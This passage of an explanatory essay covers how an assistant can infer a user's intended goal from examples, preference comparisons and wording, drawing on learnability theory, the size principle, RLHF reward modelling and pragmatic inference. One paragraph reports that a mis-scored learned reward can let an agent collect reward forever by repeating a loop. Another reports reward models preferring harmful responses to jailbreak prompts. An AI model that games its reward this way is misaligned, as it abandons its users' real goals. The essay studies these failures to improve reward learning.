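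But an assistant may not need to find the exact boundary. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) changed Gold's task so that the learner has to produce new members of K but doesn't have to identify K. According to Karbasi and colleagues, the pair proved that for any list of candidate sets that are each infinite, some learner can eventually do this without error. For example, after seeing only the number 12, a learner can't tell whether K is the multiples of 12, of 6 or of 1, but 24, 36 and 48 belong to K in every case.

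An assistant that proposes only early flights relies on the same kind of overlap, but it may leave out much of what the user would accept. Karbasi and colleagues cite several results showing that learners that must also cover the range of K face a harder task, in some cases as hard as identification. The telephone user who would like the $180 flight needs this broader kind of assistant.

### The size principle

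Gold's teacher can present examples in any order and may not have reached the late flights yet, so even a thousand early flights give the learner no information about whether late ones are acceptable. Learners can do better if they know something about how the examples were produced.

Under *strong sampling*, the examples come from the intended set itself. In the simplest version each example is an independent random draw, and every member of the set is equally likely. A reading h that accepts |h| flights then assigns probability 1/|h| to each of them. If n examples all fit the reading, their likelihood is

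P(D | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

and if any example doesn't fit, it is zero. The likelihood ratio between the two readings of the flight request is therefore

P(D | S) / P(D | W) = (|W| / |S|)ⁿ = (100/20)ⁿ = 5ⁿ.

Each early flight favours the stronger reading 5 to 1, because that reading spreads its probability over a fifth as many flights. This is the *size principle*. When several readings fit the examples, the smaller ones become more probable relative to the larger ones, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples.

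Suppose the prior odds are 10 to 1 against the stronger reading. Three early flights multiply the odds in its favour by 5³ = 125, bringing them to 12.5 to 1.

Under *weak sampling*, the examples arise independently of the goal and the user labels them afterwards. For example, the assistant might draw three flights at random from the 100 and ask about each. If all three are early, the user will approve them under either reading, and the chance of drawing them was also the same under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 10 to 1 against the stronger reading, even after thirty such approvals.

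The size principle also favours readings that are stronger still. If the three examples are different flights, the reading that accepts only those three has a likelihood (20/3)³, or about 296, times that of the arrival-time reading. Only the prior can keep it from being the more probable reading. There are 161,700 ways to choose three flights from 100. If these lists together have the same prior probability as the arrival-time reading and share it equally, the arrival-time reading is still about 546 times as probable as the list of those three flights. But after seven examples, all from the same three flights, the list would be about 3.6 times as probable as the arrival-time reading, and the user may well want only those flights.

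Drawing examples at random is not enough on its own to identify the stronger goal. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results, which build on Gold's and Angluin's, carry over to randomly generated examples. To apply the size principle, a learner must also know how probable each example would be under each reading.

### Infants and squeaking balls

Psychologists have tested whether people consider where their examples come from. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), an experimenter showed infants aged about 15 months a transparent-fronted box of blue and yellow balls. She took out some blue balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave each infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

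The infants could infer that all the balls squeaked or that only the blue ones did. The second possibility corresponds to the stronger reading because it covers fewer balls. Three squeaking blue balls fit both. But if all the balls squeaked and the experimenter was choosing from those that did, drawing three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box would be surprising.

| Box | Blue balls shown | How they left the box | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball | Model's likelihood ratio, all squeak to only blue |
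|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | 3 | Experimenter took them out | 80% | 0.59 |
| Mostly yellow | 3 | Experimenter took them out | 33% and 38% (two groups) | 0.03 |
| Mostly yellow | 2 | Experimenter took them out | 47% | 0.12 |
| Mostly yellow | 1 | Experimenter took it out | 82% (two groups) | 0.40 |
| Mostly yellow | 3 | They fell out when she shook the box | 76% | 1.00 |
| Mostly blue | 3 | She searched for each one | 73% | 0.42 |

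The clearest comparison is between the groups that saw three blue balls leave the mostly yellow box. When the experimenter took the balls out by hand, about a third of the infants squeezed the yellow ball. When the balls fell out of the upturned box, about three quarters did. Gweon and colleagues also checked that seeing more squeezing did not cause the effect. In one of the groups that saw a single blue ball, the experimenter squeezed it six times, and 82% of the infants still tried the yellow one.

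The last column comes from a model in which the infant is also unsure how the experimenter chose. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, n the number of blue balls shown, and α the prior probability that she was choosing only from balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, the chance of drawing n blue ones is βⁿ however she chose. If only the blue ones squeak, the chance is 1 when she chose from the squeaking balls and βⁿ when she chose from the whole box. The likelihood ratio is therefore

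L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ).

Shaking the box sets α to 0, so L = 1 and the draws provide no evidence. The deliberate search in the last row sets α to 1, and α is 0.5 in the remaining rows.

By this formula, a learner that doesn't know how its examples arose can still strongly favour the stronger reading. In the flight request, the share of early flights is 0.2. If strong and weak sampling are equally likely at the start, three early flights give L = 0.008/0.504, which favours the stronger reading 63 to 1. Certainty about strong sampling would have given 125 to 1, so the doubt reduces the odds only by a factor of about two. A run of early flights is also evidence that the user's goal influenced which flights appeared.

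Gweon and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how often infants squeezed in eight groups, and found a correlation of 0.97. A model that always assumed strong sampling did nearly as well, at 0.92, and one that always assumed weak sampling had no predictive value. The results therefore don't establish whether infants expect strong sampling by default or work out the sampling process from what they see. The groups were also small, with 15 to 17 infants in each.

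Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the choice of hypotheses in the model is arbitrary. An infant might also wonder how the experimenter chose the yellow ball, or suppose that some fraction of each colour squeaks. Davis and Marcus count 43 logically distinct combinations of such possibilities and thousands of reasonable models based on them. Their objection weakens the claim that infants perform this particular calculation, but it does not account for the difference between balls taken out by hand and balls shaken out of the box.

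### Experiments with adults

The number of examples affects adults' guesses too, though not always by much. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum showed six people on-screen dots representing healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. He told them the dots were random examples from a rectangle of healthy levels and asked them to guess the rectangle. People drew rectangles that extended well beyond the outermost dots when they saw only a few, and tighter rectangles when they saw more dots over the same range.

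A learner that follows the subset principle would always stop at the outermost dots, and one that assumes weak sampling would leave the same margin beyond them no matter how many dots it saw. A model based on the size principle fitted the average results closely. But the participants were told in advance that the sampling was random, so the study doesn't show what people assume about sampling when they aren't told.

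Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people generalise differently depending on how they are told the examples were chosen. He asked 41 students to compare arguments such as "Lions secrete uric acid crystals, therefore raccoons do" with a longer version that mentioned house cats, lions and tigers. By the size principle, three cat examples suggest that only cats have the property, so the longer argument should be weaker. One group read that the facts came from random pages in a book section about animals with the property (strong sampling). Another read that somebody had picked each animal and then looked up whether it had the property (weak sampling). People followed the size principle more often when the instructions described strong sampling, but they did not follow it consistently.

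*Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, by Navarro, Dry and Lee, found a smaller effect still. Participants saw, for example, temperatures at which a bacterium could survive and judged whether it would survive at others. When more examples did not extend the range on one side, participants' estimates for temperatures beyond that side fell, as they should have, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points in one experiment and 3.0 in another. In the second experiment, some participants read that a local guide had given them the examples, and others read that they had collected the examples themselves more or less at random. The story made no detectable difference. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* notes that instructions have more effect when the other questions in an experiment also fit the story.

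The averages conceal large differences between people. Navarro and colleagues describe each person with a number θ, the probability that any given example is strongly sampled. If X is the set of all possible examples, an example that fits reading h has the likelihood

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|.

θ = 0 corresponds to weak sampling and θ = 1 to strong sampling. Some participants were close to each extreme, and many had modest values in between.

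If the 100 cheap flights are all the possible examples, an early flight now favours the stronger reading by 1 + 4θ to 1. With θ = 0.2, a cautious value that Navarro and colleagues mention, three early flights multiply the odds by only 5.8, so prior odds of 10 to 1 against the stronger reading become 1.7 to 1 against. A fourth early flight makes them roughly even. Any θ above zero eventually leads to the same conclusion, but with θ = 0.0001 it would take nearly 5,800 early flights just to reach even odds.

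### What demonstration data resemble

Whether a learner should apply the size principle to demonstrations depends on how people produced them. A user's bookings come from the flights the user finds acceptable, as strong sampling requires, but they aren't a random sample of those flights. People choose what they like best, and often choose the same thing again.

Navarro and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone learning how strong beer is. The learner's first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol. If these were four random draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong. But two are the same beer, and all four are Australian and sold in similar places. A learner who ignored this would be very surprised by Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol.

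A booking record can mislead in the same way. If one booking of an early Monday flight favours the stronger reading by 5 to 1, then ten bookings of that flight, treated as independent, favour it by 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million to 1. But if the user thought about the choice once and then repeated it out of habit, the ten bookings are only about as strong as evidence as one.

Preferences that have nothing to do with the meeting also weaken the evidence. Suppose a user who doesn't care about arriving on time always buys the cheapest ticket, and the cheapest flight is an early one 90% of the time. That user will choose an early flight 90% of the time, while a user who does care will always choose one. Each early booking therefore favours the stronger reading by only 1.11 to 1 (1/0.9). After three early bookings, prior odds of 10 to 1 against that reading fall only to 7.3 to 1, and it would take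 22 to make it the more likely one.

Filtering examples by approval can turn weak sampling into strong sampling. Suppose the assistant proposes flights at random and a developer keeps only those the user approves. If the user meant the stronger reading, the developer has discarded about four proposals for every one kept. If the user meant the weaker reading, the developer has discarded nothing, and about 80% of the kept flights should be late. A filtered record of three early flights therefore favours the stronger reading 125 to 1. If the assistant had only ever proposed those three flights, they would favour neither reading.

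The opposite mistake, assuming strong sampling where there was none, is more dangerous. Ten approvals on the website that hides late flights are no evidence about late flights, but a learner that assumed strong sampling would again reach odds of almost 10 million to 1 for the stronger reading, and it would be wrong about every telephone user. The list of approved flights looks the same in all these cases, so a developer who wants to apply the size principle has to record how the list was produced, including which flights the website left out and which proposals somebody later deleted.

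If a teacher chose the examples, the absence of late flights is better evidence for the stronger reading than it would be in a random sample, because a teacher who meant the weaker reading would probably include at least one to show that they are acceptable. Similar reasoning applies to speakers who choose their words.

### What negative examples add

A *negative example* is a case that someone has marked as unacceptable. If the user makes no mistakes, one rejected late flight rules out the weaker reading, however the user came to see that flight.

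Gold also recognised the value of such examples. In another version of his model, the teacher goes through every possible item, not just the members of K, and labels each as inside or outside the set. A learner can then identify the target in any list of candidates by guessing the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of K disagrees with K about at least one item, and the learner rejects that candidate by the time the teacher has labelled that item. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually guesses K and never changes its guess. This method works even when the candidates are all the finite sets of whole numbers together with the set of all whole numbers.

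Karbasi and colleagues apply both versions of the model to false statements by language models, which they call hallucinations. Here K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements a language model produces. A detector can check whether any given statement is in G, and it must eventually decide whether every statement in G is true, that is, whether G is a subset of K.

A detector that sees only true statements can provably succeed for exactly those collections that satisfy Angluin's condition. If a learner can identify K, the set of true statements, a detector can check more and more of the model's statements against the learner's guess. Conversely, a learner can use a working detector to identify K. It treats each candidate set in turn as a language model's output and uses the detector to test that output for falsehoods. The true examples eliminate candidates that lack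 something in K, and the detector eliminates those that contain something extra, so the first candidate to pass both tests is K.

With labelled examples of true and false statements, detection becomes possible for every collection. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a statement labelled "false" that the language model produces, and reports none until then. It doesn't need a list of candidates.

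Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples from experts are "fundamentally necessary" for reliable detection. Their argument covers collections that fail Angluin's condition and detectors that have no further information about how the true examples arose. A learner that has that information can use the size principle, although this gives probabilities rather than proofs. The positive result assumes that every possible statement is eventually labelled and that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

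Most negative examples also don't help decide between any two particular readings. Suppose the website lists 1,000 flights, and 900 cost more than $500. Only the 80 late cheap flights are distinguishing cases, so if the assistant asks about 25 flights at random, it has a 12% chance of missing all of them. Preference comparisons have a further limitation as negative evidence, because the losing option may still be acceptable.

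A rejection can rule out one reading and still leave others open. If all the flights offered cost under $500 and the user rejects a late one with a stopover, "under $500" is wrong, but the user could have meant either "lands before the meeting" or "direct". Rejecting a late direct flight is more informative because it rules out both "under $500" and "direct". Approving an early flight with a stopover would also rule out "direct", but not "under $500".

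## What preference comparisons reveal

Users may find it easier to say which of two flights is better than to say whether either is acceptable, so an assistant might ask for comparisons. Chatbot developers collect such comparisons on a large scale in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward function, called a *reward model*, to their choices.

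Whether a comparison can distinguish two readings depends on the options being compared. Suppose the assistant shows the user a $400 flight that lands before the meeting and a $600 flight that lands after it has started. Under either reading of the request, the $400 flight is acceptable and the $600 flight isn't. If every pair is like this, with the better flight both cheaper and on time, even 20,000 choices provide no evidence about which reading the user meant.

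Now suppose both flights cost under $500 and one lands late. The stronger reading favours the on-time flight, but the weaker reading accepts both equally. No single choice can contradict the weaker reading, because a user who doesn't care about arrival times still has to pick one. But that user has no reason to keep picking the on-time flight, so a long run of choices can help distinguish the two readings.

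### From choices to rewards

To measure how informative the run is, a learner needs a model of how people choose. Most reward learning uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which says that the probability of preferring option A to option B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 88% if A's reward is higher by 2, and to 98% if it is higher by 4.

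Suppose the stronger reading gives an on-time flight a reward 2 higher than a late one, and the weaker reading gives them equal rewards. The user compares 20 pairs of flights under $500 and picks the on-time flight 18 times. The likelihoods of those choices are

P(D | S) = 0.88¹⁸ × 0.12² ≈ 0.00145

P(D | W) = 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The likelihood ratio is about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the stronger reading. If the prior odds were 10 to 1 against that reading, the posterior odds are about 150 to 1 for it. Comparisons can also support the weaker reading. If the user had picked each kind of flight 10 times, the ratio would have been about 5,900 to 1 in favour of the weaker reading.

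This result depends on the assumed difference of 2. If the user picks the on-time flight 14 times out of 20, the choices favor the weaker reading by about 2 to 1, because a difference of 2 predicts more consistent choices than that. But the same choices would favor a stronger reading with a difference of 0.85 over the weaker one by about 5 to 1. In practice, learners estimate the difference from the choices, so they have to allow for the fact that the best-fitting difference always explains the data at least as well as no difference.

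The 1,500 to 1 ratio also compares only two candidates. It shows that something other than the price limit influenced the user, but it doesn't identify what that was. If the on-time flight was also the shorter one in all 20 pairs, a preference for shorter trips explains the choices equally well, because it predicts the same 88%.

### Better or good enough

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between rewards. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. A user who would refuse a late flight and a user who merely prefers to be early can therefore give the same 18 answers out of 20.

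A user who requires an early flight and one who only prefers it need different treatment once the early flights have sold out. Suppose both value an early flight at 2 and a late flight at 0, but differ in the value b they place on no booking. If b is 1, the assistant should report that no suitable flight exists, and if b is −1, it should book the late flight. Both users rank the flights the same way, so comparisons between flights can't be used to determine b. To find out whether late flights are acceptable, the assistant has to include "book nothing" in the comparison.

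Adding a constant to every reward can even reverse a goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point for every step, so its best strategy is to reach its destination quickly. If 2 points were added to each step, the agent would gain 1 point per step, and its best strategy would be never to arrive. But comparisons between stretches of behaviour with the same number of steps would not change, because both sides would gain the same amount.

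### Comparing whole courses of action

Suppose people make unlimited comparisons between complete sequences of decisions and chance events, such as whole journeys, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Skalse and colleagues prove that these data determine the reward function except for the rewards of events that can never happen and any potential shaping that gives every starting point the same potential. Neither exception affects which strategy is best as long as the environment stays the same.

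These comparisons therefore resolve an ambiguity that a traveller's booking record could not. The three travellers in the earlier table chose the flight over the train equally often, although one wanted to be punctual, one simply liked flying, and one hoped for a delay. If they compare an on-time journey with a late one, the model predicts that they will prefer the on-time journey 73%, 50% and 0.01% of the time respectively.

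If people can also compare parts of journeys, including a single step against no step at all, the shaping ambiguity disappears too. The data then determine the reward for every event possible in the environment.

These results depend on people making mistakes in the way the model describes. If people always chose the option with the higher reward, the data would show only how they rank the options. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who never errs will prefer the prize to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so their comparisons of outcomes can't show whether to gamble.

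Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors would eventually reveal the size of the prize, but this may take many comparisons. The person would mistakenly prefer the safe result about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. The errors might also have another cause. A user who accidentally picks the wrong option 12% of the time, regardless of what is at stake, will choose the on-time flight 88% of the time too, but that rate doesn't measure how much they care. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

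### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

So far, the person has judged a course of action by adding up its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which the decisions reduced the total reward the agent could expect. In one of their examples, two agents each take two steps, with a reward of −1 per step. The first moves towards its destination and the second moves away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4. Most people would probably prefer the first.

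The two methods agree when the courses of action start in the same place, run to completion and involve no chance. They can disagree about flights because delays are partly luck. Suppose a user who wants to be punctual compares two completed trips under $500. The first trip's flight is usually on time but was late that day, while the second's is usually late but was early. A user who judges outcomes will prefer the second trip, and one who judges decisions will prefer the first. If the user prefers the first, a learner that assumes they judge outcomes will treat this as evidence for the weaker reading, by about 4 to 1 if the reward difference is 2. Yet this user wants what the stronger reading requires.

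Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify all the best strategies for a task, even if people never make mistakes. Comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this. But knowing the best strategies doesn't mean knowing the reward. For all three travellers in the table, the flight has a regret of 0 and the train 0.1. If they judge decisions by regret, their comparisons are identical, so the learner can't tell which travellers should switch to the train when the flight becomes less reliable.

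Knox and colleagues taught participants how a delivery van earned and lost money on a grid of streets, then asked which of two short drives they preferred. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these better than the summed-reward model, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 against 0.62. Random guessing would score 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the participants' actual choices, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The advantage is small and comes from a single task in which participants had learned the rewards beforehand.

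A learner that assumes people judge by summed reward can still do well if they actually judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a learner learns roughly how far each action falls short of the best one available, and treats this as the reward. If it learns this exactly, the best strategies stay the same, but small errors can be harmful. The best action in each situation should score 0, and if the learner scores some of these actions slightly above 0, an agent may be able to collect reward forever by repeating a loop.

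### Features that vary independently

Even if the user judges outcomes and chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the learner still has to work out which features of the flights caused the choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of causal inference, like estimating a drug's effect from patients' records, and list conditions that, if all met, would let the learner solve it.

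The first three assumptions are standard in causal inference. The recorded label must be the choice the person actually makes when shown that pair (*consistency*). Nothing unrecorded may influence both which pairs people see and which options they prefer (*unconfoundedness*). Every pair must have some chance of being shown (*positivity*). No dataset of text can satisfy positivity, because there are too many possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features such as truthfulness or length. A set of features must capture everything about the responses that affects people's preferences, and every combination of those features must be able to occur. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

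The 20 flight pairs didn't meet the requirement that all combinations can occur, because the on-time flight was always shorter. Suppose instead that it was shorter in 18 pairs and longer in 2. In the 18 pairs, the arrival-time reading and "prefers shorter trips" both predict an 88% chance that the user picks the on-time flight, so those labels can't distinguish the two readings. In the other 2, the arrival-time reading predicts 88% and the shorter-trip reading 12%, so each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4 towards one reading or the other. If the user picks the on-time flight both times, the odds become 55 to 1 in favour of the arrival-time reading. If the user picks one of each, the odds don't change. Only 2 of the 20 labels help distinguish these readings, so it helps to choose pairs deliberately.

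Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much correlation between two qualities of a response affects reward models. They took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, and tested the models on new pairs.

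| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation in testing | Accuracy with a negative correlation in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would hardly notice the problem, because accuracy there falls by less than 2 points. It falls by almost 7 points on data where good instruction-following no longer tends to come with truthfulness. In the full dataset, UltraFeedback, the correlation between the scores for these two qualities was 0.63. None of the correlations was perfect, so these models could in principle have learned the right weights from enough data, but strong correlations leave few pairs that help separate one quality from the other.

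Confounding is harder to detect because its cause may not be in the records. Many companies collect preferences from users who write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices might score technical answers higher for anyone who asks a specialised question, including a worried patient.

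To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others, who saw different kinds of prompts, judged which was less harmful. Their version included artificial labels that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had added for the missing combinations, such as how someone concerned with helpfulness would judge responses to a harmful request. When the training data contained none of these combinations, all three types of reward model they tried got under 55% of them right. Accuracy improved as they added more. One model, which they had designed to ignore the type of prompt, improved more than the others, but it too needed some examples of these combinations.

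### Annotators with different goals

A reward model that combines many people's choices may not represent what any of them wants. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that when annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

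Suppose 60% of users join their meetings by telephone and want the lowest fare. The other 40% must attend in person and want the cheapest flight that arrives in time. When all the users compare a $180 flight that arrives too late for the meeting with a $460 flight that arrives in time, 60% choose the $180 flight, and so does the model.

If we add an early flight for $480, the $180 flight beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The $460 flight beats the $180 one 40% of the time, but everybody prefers it to the $480 one, so its average is 70%. The model now ranks the $460 flight first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding an option that no one would choose has moved the inferred goal from the lowest fare to an early arrival.

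Borda count also gives little weight to how much an outcome matters to the people it affects. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about a grant for people on low incomes. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so it learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

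The same paper proves that no method can always recover each option's average benefit from comparisons alone when hidden context affects those comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model usually ranks options by average benefit if individual differences behave like random noise that is similar for every option. The grant doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree about it far more than about most other content.

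Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on the HH-RLHF dataset. "Be helpful and harmless" is a stronger reading than "be helpful", but each annotator judged only one of the two qualities. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

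The researchers also trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The range tends to be wide when the two groups of annotators would disagree. When one of these models scored each response near the bottom of its range, it rated the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of cases. Its helpfulness judgments were about as good as when it used the average of the range, but slightly worse than the ordinary model's. This cautious scoring favours the stronger reading, but the comparisons alone can't show that users want that much caution.

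### What a split vote means

Disagreement between annotators doesn't always mean that they have different goals. Suppose the choices between an early and a late flight divide evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that if the labels are anonymous and annotators must pick one option, such a split fits several accounts equally well. Three of them are:

| Explanation | Same person disagrees with their earlier answer | Two people disagree with each other | Would answer "no preference" if allowed |
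|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a favourite, but it varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer early, half always prefer late | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A 50% split among many people doesn't mean that the weaker reading is right for each of them, even though it predicted 50% in the earlier calculation. In the second row, it is wrong for at least the half who always want to be early. Even a 90% vote for early flights is ambiguous. Every user might prefer them 90% of the time, or 80% of users might always prefer them while the other 20% choose at random because they don't care.

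Saravanan and colleagues prove that two changes to data collection can separate these explanations, but only when used together. Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and allowing people to express no preference shows how many are indifferent. The proof assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the person's stable preferences, which would be false if people remembered their first answer. They tested their method only on simulated data.

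Real annotators change their answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to judge pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had asked before. Three days later, the study invited ten participants back to judge 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Someone with an 80% chance of choosing a particular response each time, independently of their earlier choice, would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, so these figures are roughly what moderate preferences and ordinary noise would produce.

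This kind of noise weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. If 30% of the user's labels were coin tosses, the user would be expected to choose the on-time flight 77% of the time under the stronger reading, instead of 88%. If the user chose it 18 times out of 20, the evidence would then favour the stronger reading by about 480 to 1 instead of 1,500 to 1.

Other inconsistencies are more serious. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored items out of 100 instead of comparing pairs, and looked for cases where the same annotator had scored nearly identical items. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

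In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 240 of 673 (35.7%). That overstates the inconsistency, because in 392 of those cases the researchers thought the prompts should receive different ratings. In the other 281 cases, where the prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

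In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels would probably learn a stricter standard. It is unclear whether that standard is closer to what people want, since an annotator who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

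## What an instruction implies beyond its literal meaning

People often use words to convey more than the words strictly mean, so the wording of an instruction can provide evidence about a user's goal that their flight choices in a booking record or a set of comparisons do not. The philosopher H. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the classic account of how this works. It treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners expect speakers to say as much as the occasion requires. When a speaker says less, the listener looks for a reason, which is often that the fuller statement would have been false.

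If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", most people will conclude that she left at least one. Her sentence would be literally true even if she had eaten them all, and she could add "in fact, I ate all of them" without contradicting herself. "Some but not all" is therefore a stronger reading than the literal one. Listeners reach it by asking why she chose these words over others, which is called *pragmatic inference*. A user who tells an assistant to "cancel some of my bookings" relies on the same inference. Cancelling every booking would satisfy the literal instruction but displease the user.

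### From "some" to "not all"

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically in the *Rational Speech Act* model. The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words according to how well they would inform that listener. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the words to what the speaker probably had in mind. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the model with the example of the cookies. In its usual form, the last two steps are

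P(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^β

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

Here L₀(w | u) is the probability that the literal listener assigns to situation w after hearing the words u, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the most informative words.

Suppose Alice either ate some but not all of the cookies or ate all of them, both are equally likely, and she can say only "some" or "all". With β = 1, she chooses true words in proportion to how well they inform:

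| What Alice ate | Literal listener's belief in this after "some" | After "all" | Chance that Alice says "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 50% | 100% | 33% |

Alice is three times as likely to say "some" if she left a few as if she ate them all, so the pragmatic listener's belief in "some but not all" rises from 50% to 75%. The inference becomes stronger if Alice chooses her words more carefully. With β = 3, she would say "some" only one time in nine after eating them all, and the listener's belief would reach 90%.

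A strong enough prior can outweigh the 3 to 1 ratio. A listener who knows that Alice finishes the packet nine times out of ten will give "some but not all" a probability of only 25% after she says "some". The inference also fails if Alice doesn't know how many cookies there were, because then she has another reason not to say "all".

The same arithmetic gives a different kind of result for the flight request, where it favours the weaker reading. Suppose the user could ask for "a flight under $500" or "a flight under $500 that lands before my meeting". The shorter request fits either goal, and the longer one fits only the stronger reading. A user who meant the stronger reading would then make the shorter request only a third of the time, while one who meant the weaker reading would always make it, so the shorter request favours the weaker reading by 3 to 1.

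In both cases, the listener rules out what the speaker could have said but didn't. Ruling out "all" makes Alice's sentence stronger. But if the user's silence about the meeting is a reason to rule out the arrival time, the request keeps its weaker reading.

### What silence implies

The more often people with that need would mention it, the more strongly the omission counts against it. If a user who needs to arrive on time would say so with probability m, such a user stays silent with probability 1 − m. A user without that need always stays silent, so silence multiplies the odds that the user has the need by 1 − m.

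If m is 0.9, silence counts 10 to 1 against the need. If the need is so obvious that only 5% of users with it would state it, m is 0.05 and silence counts only 1.05 to 1 against it. Suppose 95% of users who fly to a meeting need to arrive on time, so the prior odds are 19 to 1. After silence, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1 if m is 0.9, but only to about 18 to 1 if m is 0.05.

Silence can even favour the stronger reading, because people tend to mention exceptions to what everyone assumes. Someone who orders filet mignon doesn't ask for it to be cooked, but would say so if they wanted it raw. Suppose the user knows that the assistant can see the calendar. A user who will join the meeting by telephone might then say "ignore the meeting" 80% of the time and stay silent 20% of the time, while a user who must attend in person might stay silent 95% of the time. Silence would then be 4.75 times as likely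 from the user who must attend in person.

The same words from users with the same goals can thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what the user thinks the assistant already knows. A user who has forgotten that the assistant can see the calendar will probably mention the arrival time if it matters, so silence is evidence that it doesn't. If the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to have remembered or forgotten, it should expect a user with the need to stay silent 52.5% of the time and a telephone user 60% of the time. Silence is then only 1.1 to 1 evidence against the need, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it and has to rely on its prior or ask a clarifying question.

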